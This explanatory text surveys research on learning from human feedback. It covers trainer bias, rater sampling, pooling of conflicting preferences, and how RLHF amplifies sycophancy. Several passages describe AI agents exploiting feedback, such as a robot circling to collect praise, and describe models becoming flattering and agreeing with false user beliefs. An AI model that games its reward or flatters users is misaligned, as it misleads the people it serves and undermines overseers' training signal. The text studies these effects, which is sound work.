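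Most trainers adapted to discount factors of 0.99 and 1 by giving more blame than praise, and one trainer with a factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of the trainers who gave mostly blame still created a positive circuit somewhere in the maze.

A habit that 45 of 46 people have is a shared bias in the four-part sum, so averaging over more trainers would not remove it. It differs from the clerk's mistake about damp because her filter still does what she wants, whereas a circling robot is useless to everyone, including its trainer. The error is treating the trainer's encouragement as an exact measure of how much the trainer values each step.

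One remedy is to stop the task from ending. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment but sent the robot back to the start whenever it found the water, so that rewards from the next attempt counted towards its total. All discount factors below 1 then gave similar success. In the example above, the same change would make repeated trips to the workshop worth 20 at a discount factor of 0.99, against 10 for circling.

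Far-sighted agents also adapted better to a change in the maze, which bears directly on overfitting to the trainer. Knox and Stone took agents that had learned the maze and blocked the best route near the water. With a discount factor of 0.99, nine of 19 agents still reached the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at smaller factors. An agent that considers only the next reward learns which steps its trainer approved. A far-sighted agent can learn the goal of those steps and might even find a better route than the trainer knows. However, agents with different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which weakens the comparison.

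The remedy may not carry over to larger tasks. In a 30-square maze, a computer can recalculate the value of every square many times between steps, but in most realistic tasks it has to concentrate on situations close to the current one. When Knox and Stone tested an algorithm that does this, the agents took a median of 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for agents that recalculated every square. They suspect that praise was again responsible. It raised the values of familiar squares, while the unvisited squares near the water kept their starting value of zero.

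### Feedback that depends on the agent's habits

TAMER and the far-sighted agents assume that the reward a trainer gives depends on the action and the situation, but not on how the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step the dog took, they moved a slider whose labels included treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, and the researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50.

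The researchers programmed the dog's movements in advance. The first two rounds differed between groups. In the third and last round, every participant saw the dog avoid the green squares but take a longer route than necessary.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the third |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the same long route | −18.3 |
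| Took the shortest correct route | −10.8 |

Participants whose dog had previously behaved worse therefore gave mild praise for the same step in the same place that others criticized. A model that assigns one fixed reward to each action would treat this difference as noise or a change of mind, although the participants may all have agreed about which route was best.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose to read feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour. The mathematical form of this comparison is the advantage function:

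A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s if it continues as usual, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the long route 6 and the shortest route 10. Switching to the long route has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, 0 for a dog that takes the long route, and −4 for one that takes the shortest route. The function also accounts for trainers who praise a good action less once the agent does it regularly, because the action's advantage then shrinks towards zero.

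The function only approximately matches the experiment. It predicts neutral feedback for a dog that repeats the long route, but participants whose dog did this gave the most negative feedback of the three groups on average, though not significantly more negative than the group whose dog had been good. Perhaps participants whose dog repeated the long route compared it with the progress they had hoped for as well as with its past behaviour.

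Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to change the agent's policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that control the policy, α is the learning rate and f is the trainer's feedback. The probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s is π(s, a), and ∇π(s, a) measures how that probability responds to small changes in θ. An agent receives more feedback on the actions it chooses more often, and dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this.

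Suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5. The learning rate is also 0.5. If the robot turns left, feedback of +1 raises θ by 0.25 and the probability to about 0.56. Feedback of −1 lowers the probability to about 0.44, and no feedback leaves it unchanged.

A satisfied trainer can therefore reduce her praise gradually and then stop. TAMER handles silence equally well, but weaker praise lowers its prediction for a good action, perhaps below its prediction for a worse one. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a case from their tests with a physical robot in which diminishing praise caused TAMER to unlearn. They used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours while it made a decision every 33 milliseconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from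 raw images in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers also prove that if the trainer's feedback matches the advantage function, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. But improvement here means improvement by the trainer's own values. If the clerk mistakenly thinks the robot should keep away from the lift, the best policy by her standard will avoid the lift.

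A change of trainer can also change the feedback, because each trainer has to estimate the agent's usual behaviour from what she has seen of it. Suppose the clerk, who remembers the robot bumping into shelves, praises it for a slow but safe turn. A colleague who has only seen it work well then takes over and criticises it for the same turn. The clerk's feedback would encourage the turn and the colleague's would discourage it, even though the two may agree completely about how the robot should move.

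### The options a demonstrator had in mind

The clerk could avoid these problems of praise and blame by leading the robot along the route herself. But if the robot only copied her movements, it would fail as soon as somebody moved a shelf. Many methods therefore try to infer a reward function, a description of what she wants, by finding the one that best explains why she chose this route over the alternatives. The robot can then use the reward function to plan its own route.

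A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × its value) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

This is called Boltzmann rationality. A larger β means the person chooses the best option more reliably. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula for preference comparisons.

The sum in the denominator requires a list of the options the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses what happens when the robot's list is wrong. Suppose the quickest way to the workshop leads through a courtyard, but the clerk believes the courtyard gate is locked, so she leads the robot along the corridor. The robot starts with two equally likely explanations of what she wants. If she cares only about speed, the courtyard is better by 2 points, and if she wants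 the robot to stay indoors, the corridor is better by 2 points.

A robot that assumes she considered both routes calculates a 12 per cent chance that she would choose the corridor under the first explanation and an 88 per cent chance under the second. After one demonstration, it puts the probability that she wants it to stay indoors at 88 per cent, and after three, at more than 99 per cent. If it correctly assumed that she had only the corridor in mind, it would learn nothing from her choice and the probability would stay at 50 per cent.

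The robot has mistaken a gap in her knowledge for a preference, and more demonstrations from her increase its confidence in the error. It would then avoid the courtyard for every colleague who wanted tools quickly. Corrections can cause the same mistake. If she pushes the robot's arm ten centimetres away from a shelf because she cannot reach farther, it may learn ten centimetres as her preferred distance.

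*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* classifies the possible mistakes about the options and finds that some, on average, neither help nor harm. In the example, the robot might wrongly believe that the clerk had also considered a route around the outside of the estate. If that route is very poor under both explanations, including it would hardly change the probabilities.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

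Even with the correct list of options, the robot can be wrong about how the person chose between them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. She walks to a reward at the bottom because she does not see the one at the top. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one, and it may therefore choose a poor reward.

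The paper also compares several kinds of irrational behaviour in randomly generated decision problems and in a car environment. When the learner was given the correct kind, the irrationality sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the differences between the kinds did. If the clerk plans only a few steps ahead, giving the algorithm this information may therefore be more useful than asking her to plan better.

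No algorithm will have a perfect model of the clerk, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that it is possible to construct small biases in a person's behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They checked these results in control tasks with simulated and human data.

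When a person chooses between two routes, a small error in estimating the probability of each choice can be harmless or dangerous. With a β of 1, the inferred difference in value is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person takes the first route. If p rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the difference rises only from 0 to 0.04. If p rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, a change of less than 0.001, the difference doubles from 6.9 to 13.8. A choice that a person makes nearly every time shows which option she prefers, but is a poor guide to how strongly she prefers it. If the clerk takes the corridor every day out of habit, the robot could infer an enormous dislike of the courtyard and avoid it even in an emergency.

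### When somebody else uses the agent

Knox and Stone judged their agents by lines cleared or steps to the goal, and Thomaz and colleagues by how much of the cake Sophie could bake. These are outside standards, like the colleague's labels for damp, so they can reveal that a person taught badly. But the experimenters had told every trainer what to teach. Neither group of experiments had one person train an agent according to her own wishes and another person then use it, so the results provide little evidence of how far an agent picks up one trainer's tastes.

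*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that experiments with policy shaping, a method that infers the trainer's preferred policy from her criticism, used a simulated oracle instead of people. Such experiments can show that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold. But a simulated trainer will not have human habits unless somebody programs them in, such as praising an empty bowl, encouraging a robot that is going in circles or forgetting about an unlocked gate.

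## Small rater groups and people who disagree

One trainer's blind spots, such as the clerk's belief that the courtyard gate is locked, do less damage when she supplies only a small part of the training data. Developers of large models therefore hire teams of raters. But a few people may still supply most of the labels, and the raters may want different things from the model.

### How much repeated labels add

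Suppose the association wants to know whether tenants prefer long or short replies, and collects 10,000 labels. If each label came from a different tenant chosen at random, the labels would be independent. If 20 tenants gave 500 labels each, a tenant who likes long replies would keep choosing them, and her later labels would mostly repeat the information in her first ones.

The correlation between two labels from the same person, written ρ, measures this repetition. At 0, her labels are no more alike than labels from two strangers. At 1, she always gives the same answer, so her second label adds nothing. The variance of the sum of her m labels contains m variances, one per label, and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large as a variance. The result exceeds the variance for independent labels by this factor:

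design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent labels that would estimate the average equally well. With 10,000 labels and a ρ of 0.1, it depends heavily on how many people did the work:

| Raters | Labels per rater | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | 196 |
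| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The 20 raters could not make up the difference by adding more labels, because their effective sample size would approach a limit of 20/0.1, or 200.

The formula agrees with the earlier table of errors, where individual bias had a variance of 0.5 and noise a variance of 1. There, ρ is 0.5/1.5, or one third, so 100 labels from one person are worth about three independent ones. The calculation leaves out shared bias, so a group can have a large effective sample size and still be wrong.

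The problem is worse when raters do unequal amounts of work. If one of the 20 raters supplies 5,250 labels and the other 19 supply 250 each, the plain average of all 10,000 labels is only about as precise as an average of 35 independent labels.

All of this concerns a single average, but a model learns much more than that, so an effective sample size of 196 does not mean that a reward model has learned from only 196 examples. Each question also has its own ρ. Clerks hardly differ over gas leaks, so 500 messages about leaks labeled by one clerk can teach a filter almost as much as 500 labeled by different clerks. Personal taste matters more in judging the tone of a reply, so ρ may be far above 0.1, and 500 labels from one clerk may teach a model only as much as a few labels from different clerks.

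Labels can also repeat one another within a single task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person's reading of the same nine texts. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted to the data in a single pass, because the comparisons had much less variety than their number suggested. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

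### Tests on people who supplied no training data

The effective sample size does not show whether a model has picked up its annotators' habits. One direct test is to split the data by person, so that nobody contributes to both training and testing. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* with three language datasets that crowdworkers wrote. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

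For each collection, the researchers chose five groups of five people who had written relatively few examples. For each group, they trained BERT, a language model then close to the best available, on everyone else's examples and tested it on the group's. They compared the results with those from a random split of the same size, in which a writer's examples could appear in both the training and test sets. In a separate experiment, they added a code for the writer's identity to every example.

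| Collection | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without and with the writer's identity | Change in accuracy on new writers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% and 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% and 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% and 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

OpenBookQA gives the clearest result, since accuracy fell for all five groups of new writers. The size of each fall is uncertain because the test sets were small. The group with the largest drop had written about 44 questions, or 0.8 per cent of the examples. In CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, and the gain from knowing the writer's identity was not statistically significant.

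Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell on new writers only because their questions were harder. For each of the most productive writers, they held out all of the writer's examples, then moved 10 to 30 per cent of them into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, training on a few of them should have made little difference. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had lacked information specific to the writer. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from difficulty.

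These annotators wrote both the questions and the answers, and the model could learn from their phrasing. In CommonsenseQA, BERT recognised the five most productive writers from their text with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. A rater who only chooses between two machine-written drafts adds no phrasing of their own, so Geva and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is in preference comparisons. They apply more directly to the first step of RLHF, where people write example answers. For InstructGPT, labellers wrote both the prompt and the answer for 11,295 of the 12,725 training examples in that step.

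Geva et al. recommend using different annotators for the test set than for the training set. For example, a colleague's labels exposed the clerk's error about damp.

### InstructGPT's labellers

Ouyang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on preference comparisons. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs. They divided these labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the training groups' choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy and the held-out group's with 69.6 per cent. Two labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time.

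In another experiment, workers who came from the same two suppliers but had not taken the screening test compared the outputs of finished models. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, about as often as the original labellers did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models are not simply overfitting to the preferences of the people who trained them.

That conclusion is reasonable for the individual tastes of workers like these, because the gap is only 2.8 points. If one labeller's quirks had dominated the reward model, accuracy on the held-out group would probably have fallen further. But the test could not detect a bias that all the labellers shared. The held-out group had passed the same screening, worked from the same instructions and could ask the same researchers questions in a shared chat room. If the screening favoured people with a certain idea of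 what counts as sensitive, labellers in both halves of every split would share that idea, which would raise both accuracy figures.

The unscreened workers' ratings are better evidence on this point, but the workers were making an easy comparison. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people who disagree about politics or tone could still agree that InstructGPT was better.

An average over all prompts can also hide a large drop in accuracy on a few of them. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 7.7 per cent asked for opinionated content. If accuracy on new labellers had dropped by 36 points on those prompts and not at all on the rest, the overall gap would still have been about 2.8 points.

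The labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves were under 35. The researchers do not claim to have captured the public's preferences. They kept the team small so they could communicate closely with full-time workers, and to save money they usually had only one person label each comparison. They acknowledge that several labels per comparison would have helped show where people disagree.

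Even a random sample of 40 people would have missed some groups entirely. A group that makes up 2 per cent of the public has a 45 per cent chance of being left out of a sample that size.

### What raters' attitudes do to their labels

Whether a missing group matters depends on how differently its members would have answered. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied this for toxic language in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearwords. The participants then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including how much they valued free speech, adhered to tradition and endorsed racist beliefs, such as the belief that racial inequality doesn't exist.

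| Posts | Attitude | Rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist beliefs | Racist | −0.57 |
| Anti-Black | Belief that hate speech is harmful | Racist | 0.53 |
| Anti-Black | Valuing free offensive speech | Racist | −0.47 |
| Swearwords | Traditionalism | Offensive | 0.25 |
| African American English | Racist beliefs | Racist | 0.09 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist-beliefs questionnaire account for about a third of the variation between people's ratings of the anti-Black posts. In PluriHarms, personal traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. The two results are compatible because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which removes most of the variation between items, and measured beliefs that bear directly on the question. The weak correlation for African American English shows that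 attitudes do not affect every kind of label equally.

When recruitment favours people who hold these attitudes, the individual bias in the four-part sum becomes shared bias. A team made up mostly of people who consider hate speech harmless would rate anti-Black posts as less racist, and its members would agree with each other.

Balancing a team by race or gender would not necessarily balance its attitudes. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white participants in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservative and traditionalist participants rated posts in African American English as more offensive than others did, and conservatives also rated them as more racist.

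Sap and colleagues also looked for such attitudes in Perspective API, a widely used commercial detector of toxic language. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). For posts in African American English, the detector agreed significantly more with people who believe there is one correct way to use English. The researchers call this a pilot study. It compared the detector with new raters and did not trace its scores back to the people who labelled its training data, so it does not show why the detector agrees more with some people than others.

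### Wider samples, and the choices offered to them

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on subjective values without bias. Two later datasets include feedback from a wider range of people.

The first is PRISM, whose inconsistent ratings came up earlier. Its participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose, including controversial ones. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models replied and the participant rated every reply. The dataset links the ratings to a detailed profile of each participant, and includes samples from Britain and the United States that roughly match the census by age, ethnicity and gender.

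*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* uses these profiles to simulate a few people choosing a model for everybody. The researchers drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a national sample, found the model they rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited the whole sample. They also drew panels of 100 from men only, from white people only, and from people aged 45 or over.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population worse. Panels of men served the American sample as a whole less well than representative panels of the same size. In the United States, white panels' choices gave the whole population slightly better outcomes on average than representative panels' choices did, but left non-white people worse off.

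No panel could have satisfied everyone. An American participant who saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random had a 45 per cent probability of rating it highest, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Most people would still have preferred one of the other three.

The simulation concerns a choice between finished models, which is much coarser than training a reward model. It also has PRISM's limitations. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and they chose their own topics, so a model's popularity in a group depends partly on what the group talked about.

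Raters can express different preferences only if the replies they compare also differ. If both drafts for a grieving tenant are secular, her choice cannot show that she would have liked a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this problem is common. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary reply from the language model Llama 3.3.

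The values came from two dimensions that account for much of the variation in a worldwide survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country, people's choices were spread widely along both. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the values in their replies. In English, almost all the replies fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and their range covered the preferences of only 41 per cent of the participants.

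That figure may be too low. GPT-4o was between 80 and 91 per cent accurate on replies whose values were known. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply, so people who were happy with a typical model's answer had less influence on the result.

The lack of variety affects training data because developers usually sample several replies from a model and ask raters to compare them. Only 15 per cent of sets of four replies included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, since it varied the wording more than the values.

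Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", and the two figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Four standard ways of adapting a model had learned little about either dimension from PRISM's original replies, even though 21 different models wrote them. All four did much better with the new sets.

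The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so developers can see where raters disagree, and 44 per cent of the judgements come with a written explanation. But a model still determines which values the replies represent, and any preference it leaves out remains invisible however many people take part.

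### What happens when conflicting preferences share one score

When raters disagree, developers usually pool all their comparisons and fit one reward model. Suppose the association trains its reply-drafting model on comparisons from a representative group of tenants. Draft A directs the tenant to an online form, and draft B gives a telephone number. Most tenants find the form slightly more convenient, but the rest have no internet access and cannot use it.

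| Tenants | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent, with internet access | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 30 per cent, without it | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.65 | A in 70 per cent of comparisons |

Draft A wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, although draft B is worth more to tenants on average. The reward model gives A the higher score because a comparison records which draft a tenant prefers but not by how much. No tenant has made a mistake, and adding more tenants in the same proportions would not change the result.

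A compromise would lose too. Suppose draft C contains both the link and the telephone number, and the extra text makes it worth 0.58 to the first group and 0.95 to the second. Its average of 0.69 is the best of the three, and neither group gives up much. But 70 per cent of tenants prefer A to C by 0.02, so A wins again.

The missing information about internet access is what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning something that affects people's choices but is not among the reward model's inputs. The paper's own example is a chatbot for students applying to American colleges. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps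 most users slightly and hurts the students who depend on it.

They prove that in such cases a reward model ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating each of the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score. Training then adjusts the scores until the win rate they predict for each option matches its win rate in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large. An option with a higher win rate therefore gets a higher score.

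The Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are only two options, but with more, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the drafting model also produces two vague replies, V and W. Tenants with internet access rank the drafts A, B, V, W, and those without it rank them B, V, W, A, because even a vague reply is better than a form they cannot open.

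| Drafts compared | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70% | 30% | A |
| A, B and V | 70% | 65% | A |
| A, B, V and W | 70% | 77% | B |

B has overtaken A, although no tenant has changed her mind about the two, because everyone prefers B to the vague replies, while 30 per cent of tenants prefer the vague replies to A. The better draft wins in this case, but only because of which bad drafts happened to be in the comparison. The kind of reply a model tends to produce can therefore affect which of the other replies wins.

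Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters a reason to answer dishonestly. If the tenants with internet access pretended to like B least, its win rate among the four drafts would fall from 77 to 30 per cent and A would win again. An anonymous crowdworker who judges unrelated prompts has little to gain from this, but a group that knows what the comparisons are for might try it.

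### How much value pooling can lose

Distortion, a concept from voting theory, measures how bad the outcome can be. It is the worst-case ratio between the highest average value of any available option and the average value of the option chosen. Gölz and colleagues (2025) apply it to preference-based training and derive bounds for it. In the example with drafts A and B, the ratio is 0.65/0.42, or about 1.5.

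If people always choose the option they value more, however slightly, this ratio can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that 51 per cent of tenants value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, even though B's average value is about 96 times as high.

Real choices are less consistent, which helps because the data then reflect how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose each tenant chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, in which a larger β means she picks the better option more reliably. With a β of 1, tenants who find A better by only 0.1 choose it 52 per cent of the time, while those who find B better by a full point choose it 73 per cent of the time. Overall, tenants now choose A in only 45 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher.

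As β rises, this information disappears. In the example, A overtakes B when β passes about 9.2. When β is large, a majority vote between two options with values between 0 and 1 can select the one with the lower average value, by a factor of almost β/2. For instance, suppose β is 10, 95.3 per cent of tenants value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and the others value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins just over half the comparisons, although B is worth 4.9 times as much on average.

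To reduce noise, developers may discard hesitant raters, or ask several people and keep only the majority's answer. Both practices make the choices in the data more decisive, which improves the data if the raters want the same thing. If they want different things, the developers may be removing the only sign of how much each group cares.

A worst-case ratio does not show how often such losses occur. These examples use values chosen to make the ratio large, and nobody can observe real tenants' values directly. β will also differ between people, so a hesitant tenant may be tired.

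### Ways of protecting the minority

One remedy is to ask tenants for scores instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to scores by squared error converges on the average value, so it would choose B over A by 0.65 to 0.42. But this works only if a score means the same thing to everyone. The first group may care just as much as the second but avoid the ends of the scale. If the association stretched each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, A's average would be 0.7 and B's 0.3, and A would win again. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which collected scores, acknowledges that they are harder to compare between people than rankings are, and noisier because scoring is more demanding.

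Developers could also give some raters more weight, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest for text that disproportionately affects a minority. In the tenants' case, B would win if each comparison from a tenant without internet access counted more than 2.33 times as much as one from another tenant. The association would need information from outside the comparisons to identify these tenants and to justify a weight of 2.5 rather than 2.

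A more radical option is to ignore averages and choose whatever is best for the group that fares worst. Chakraborty and colleagues applied this max-min principle to preference training in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). In the example, draft A gives its worst-off group 0, B gives 0.5 and the compromise C gives 0.58, so the rule selects C, which is also the best draft on average.

The max-min rule can make the majority much worse off for a very small benefit to the minority. Suppose that 99 per cent of tenants value one draft at 1 and another at 0.3, while 1 per cent value them at 0.2 and 0.3. The rule selects the second draft, which raises the value for the small group by 0.1 and lowers it for everyone else by 0.7. The result also depends on how developers divide people into groups. If they group tenants by age when the difference is internet access, each age group may contain both kinds of tenant,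 with a majority who prefer the first draft. If they make the groups very small, one group may appear worst off only because its few labels happened to be unusual.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which does not require developers to identify the groups in advance. It estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may be affecting the ratings. In a test on a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which comparisons had which aim. When the researchers penalised outputs with a wide range, the model was much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

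Caution suits that case, because an answer that is very helpful to someone with a harmful purpose should probably rank lower. It suits a political question less well, because it might favour bland, inoffensive answers that nobody wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count random inconsistency in a rater's choices as hidden context, so a wide range alone does not show whether tenants disagree with each other or individual tenants choose inconsistently.

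The appropriate remedy depends partly on whether the raters' role is extension, evidence or authority. Coyne notes that developers can give a reward model either the majority's verdict or the share of raters on each side. The verdict is often enough when raters stand in for the designers, but the share is better when they give evidence of what a community thinks.

If the raters have authority to decide, majority rule is the usual starting point. It appeals partly because people who lose one vote may win the next. Tenants without internet access wouldn't have that chance, because the majority would outvote them every time the drafting model had to choose between an online form and a telephone number.

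## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in feedback

If 70 per cent of tenants prefer the reply with the online form to the reply with the telephone number, a reward model that fits their comparisons scores the form about 0.85 higher. A policy trained on those scores may favour the form by much more than 70 to 30. If it starts out offering the two replies equally often and the penalty for departing from that starting point is weak, it may end up giving the telephone number only once in several thousand replies. Similarly, raters who only slightly prefer flattery can produce a model that flatters almost every time.

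### From a slight preference to a habit

The strength of that penalty is τ, the number that multiplies the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the last step of RLHF. (Many papers call this number β, but it is not the β that describes how reliably people choose.) The policy with the highest expected reward after the penalty has an exact form:

new probability = original probability × exp(reward/τ) / Z

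Z is the sum of original probability × exp(reward/τ) over all possible answers to the same prompt. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

To derive the formula, suppose a tiny amount of probability moves from answer B to answer A. The expected reward changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty changes in proportion to τ times the difference between ln(new/original) for A and for B. At the optimum no such move helps, so the two changes are equal. Training has therefore multiplied the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

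Suppose a tenant tells a model she is sure that opening a window will cure her mould, and she is wrong. The model can compliment her on finding the answer or politely disagree. If raters choose the flattering reply 55 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap between the two replies of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

| τ | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering replies, from a 50% start | Flattering replies, from a 10% start |
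|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

If τ is 1 and the policy starts out equally likely to give either draft, it ends up matching the raters' proportions. As τ shrinks, the policy gives the higher-scoring draft more often. Only the ratio of reward to τ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. A τ of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

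This amplification also makes RLHF useful. If the raters had chosen the more accurate draft 55 per cent of the time, the same arithmetic would have made 88 per cent of the replies accurate. But training treats a rater's bias as part of the task, so it amplifies that bias as well as the preference for accuracy.

### Which way a policy drifts

A real policy can produce a vast number of answers to one prompt, with many different scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimisation does in that case. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They measure it on prompts where the user states or implies something false, as the share of answers that endorse the false view. Their theorem gives the change in that share:

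change in share of agreeing answers = Cov(agreement, exp(reward/τ)) / Z

Agreement is 1 for an answer that endorses the user's view and 0 for any other. Optimisation makes agreement more common if agreement has a positive covariance with exp(reward/τ) under the original policy, meaning that agreeing answers have a larger exp(reward/τ) on average than the rest. When optimisation is weak (large τ), the change depends on agreement's covariance with the reward itself, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than the rest.

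Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of a bias, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose half of the original drafts correct the tenant and score 0. The other half agree with her; nine in ten of these are clumsy and score −0.3, and the rest are charming and score 1. Agreeing drafts average −0.17, so a developer who checked only the average scores would expect optimisation to make agreement less common. With τ at 1, the share of drafts that agree does fall, from 50 to 48 per cent. But it rises to 55 per cent with τ at 0.5, and to 94 per cent with τ at 0.2.

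The size of the shift also depends on how evenly the original policy split between agreeing with the user and correcting them. If it corrected the user in almost every answer, optimisation would have little agreement to amplify.

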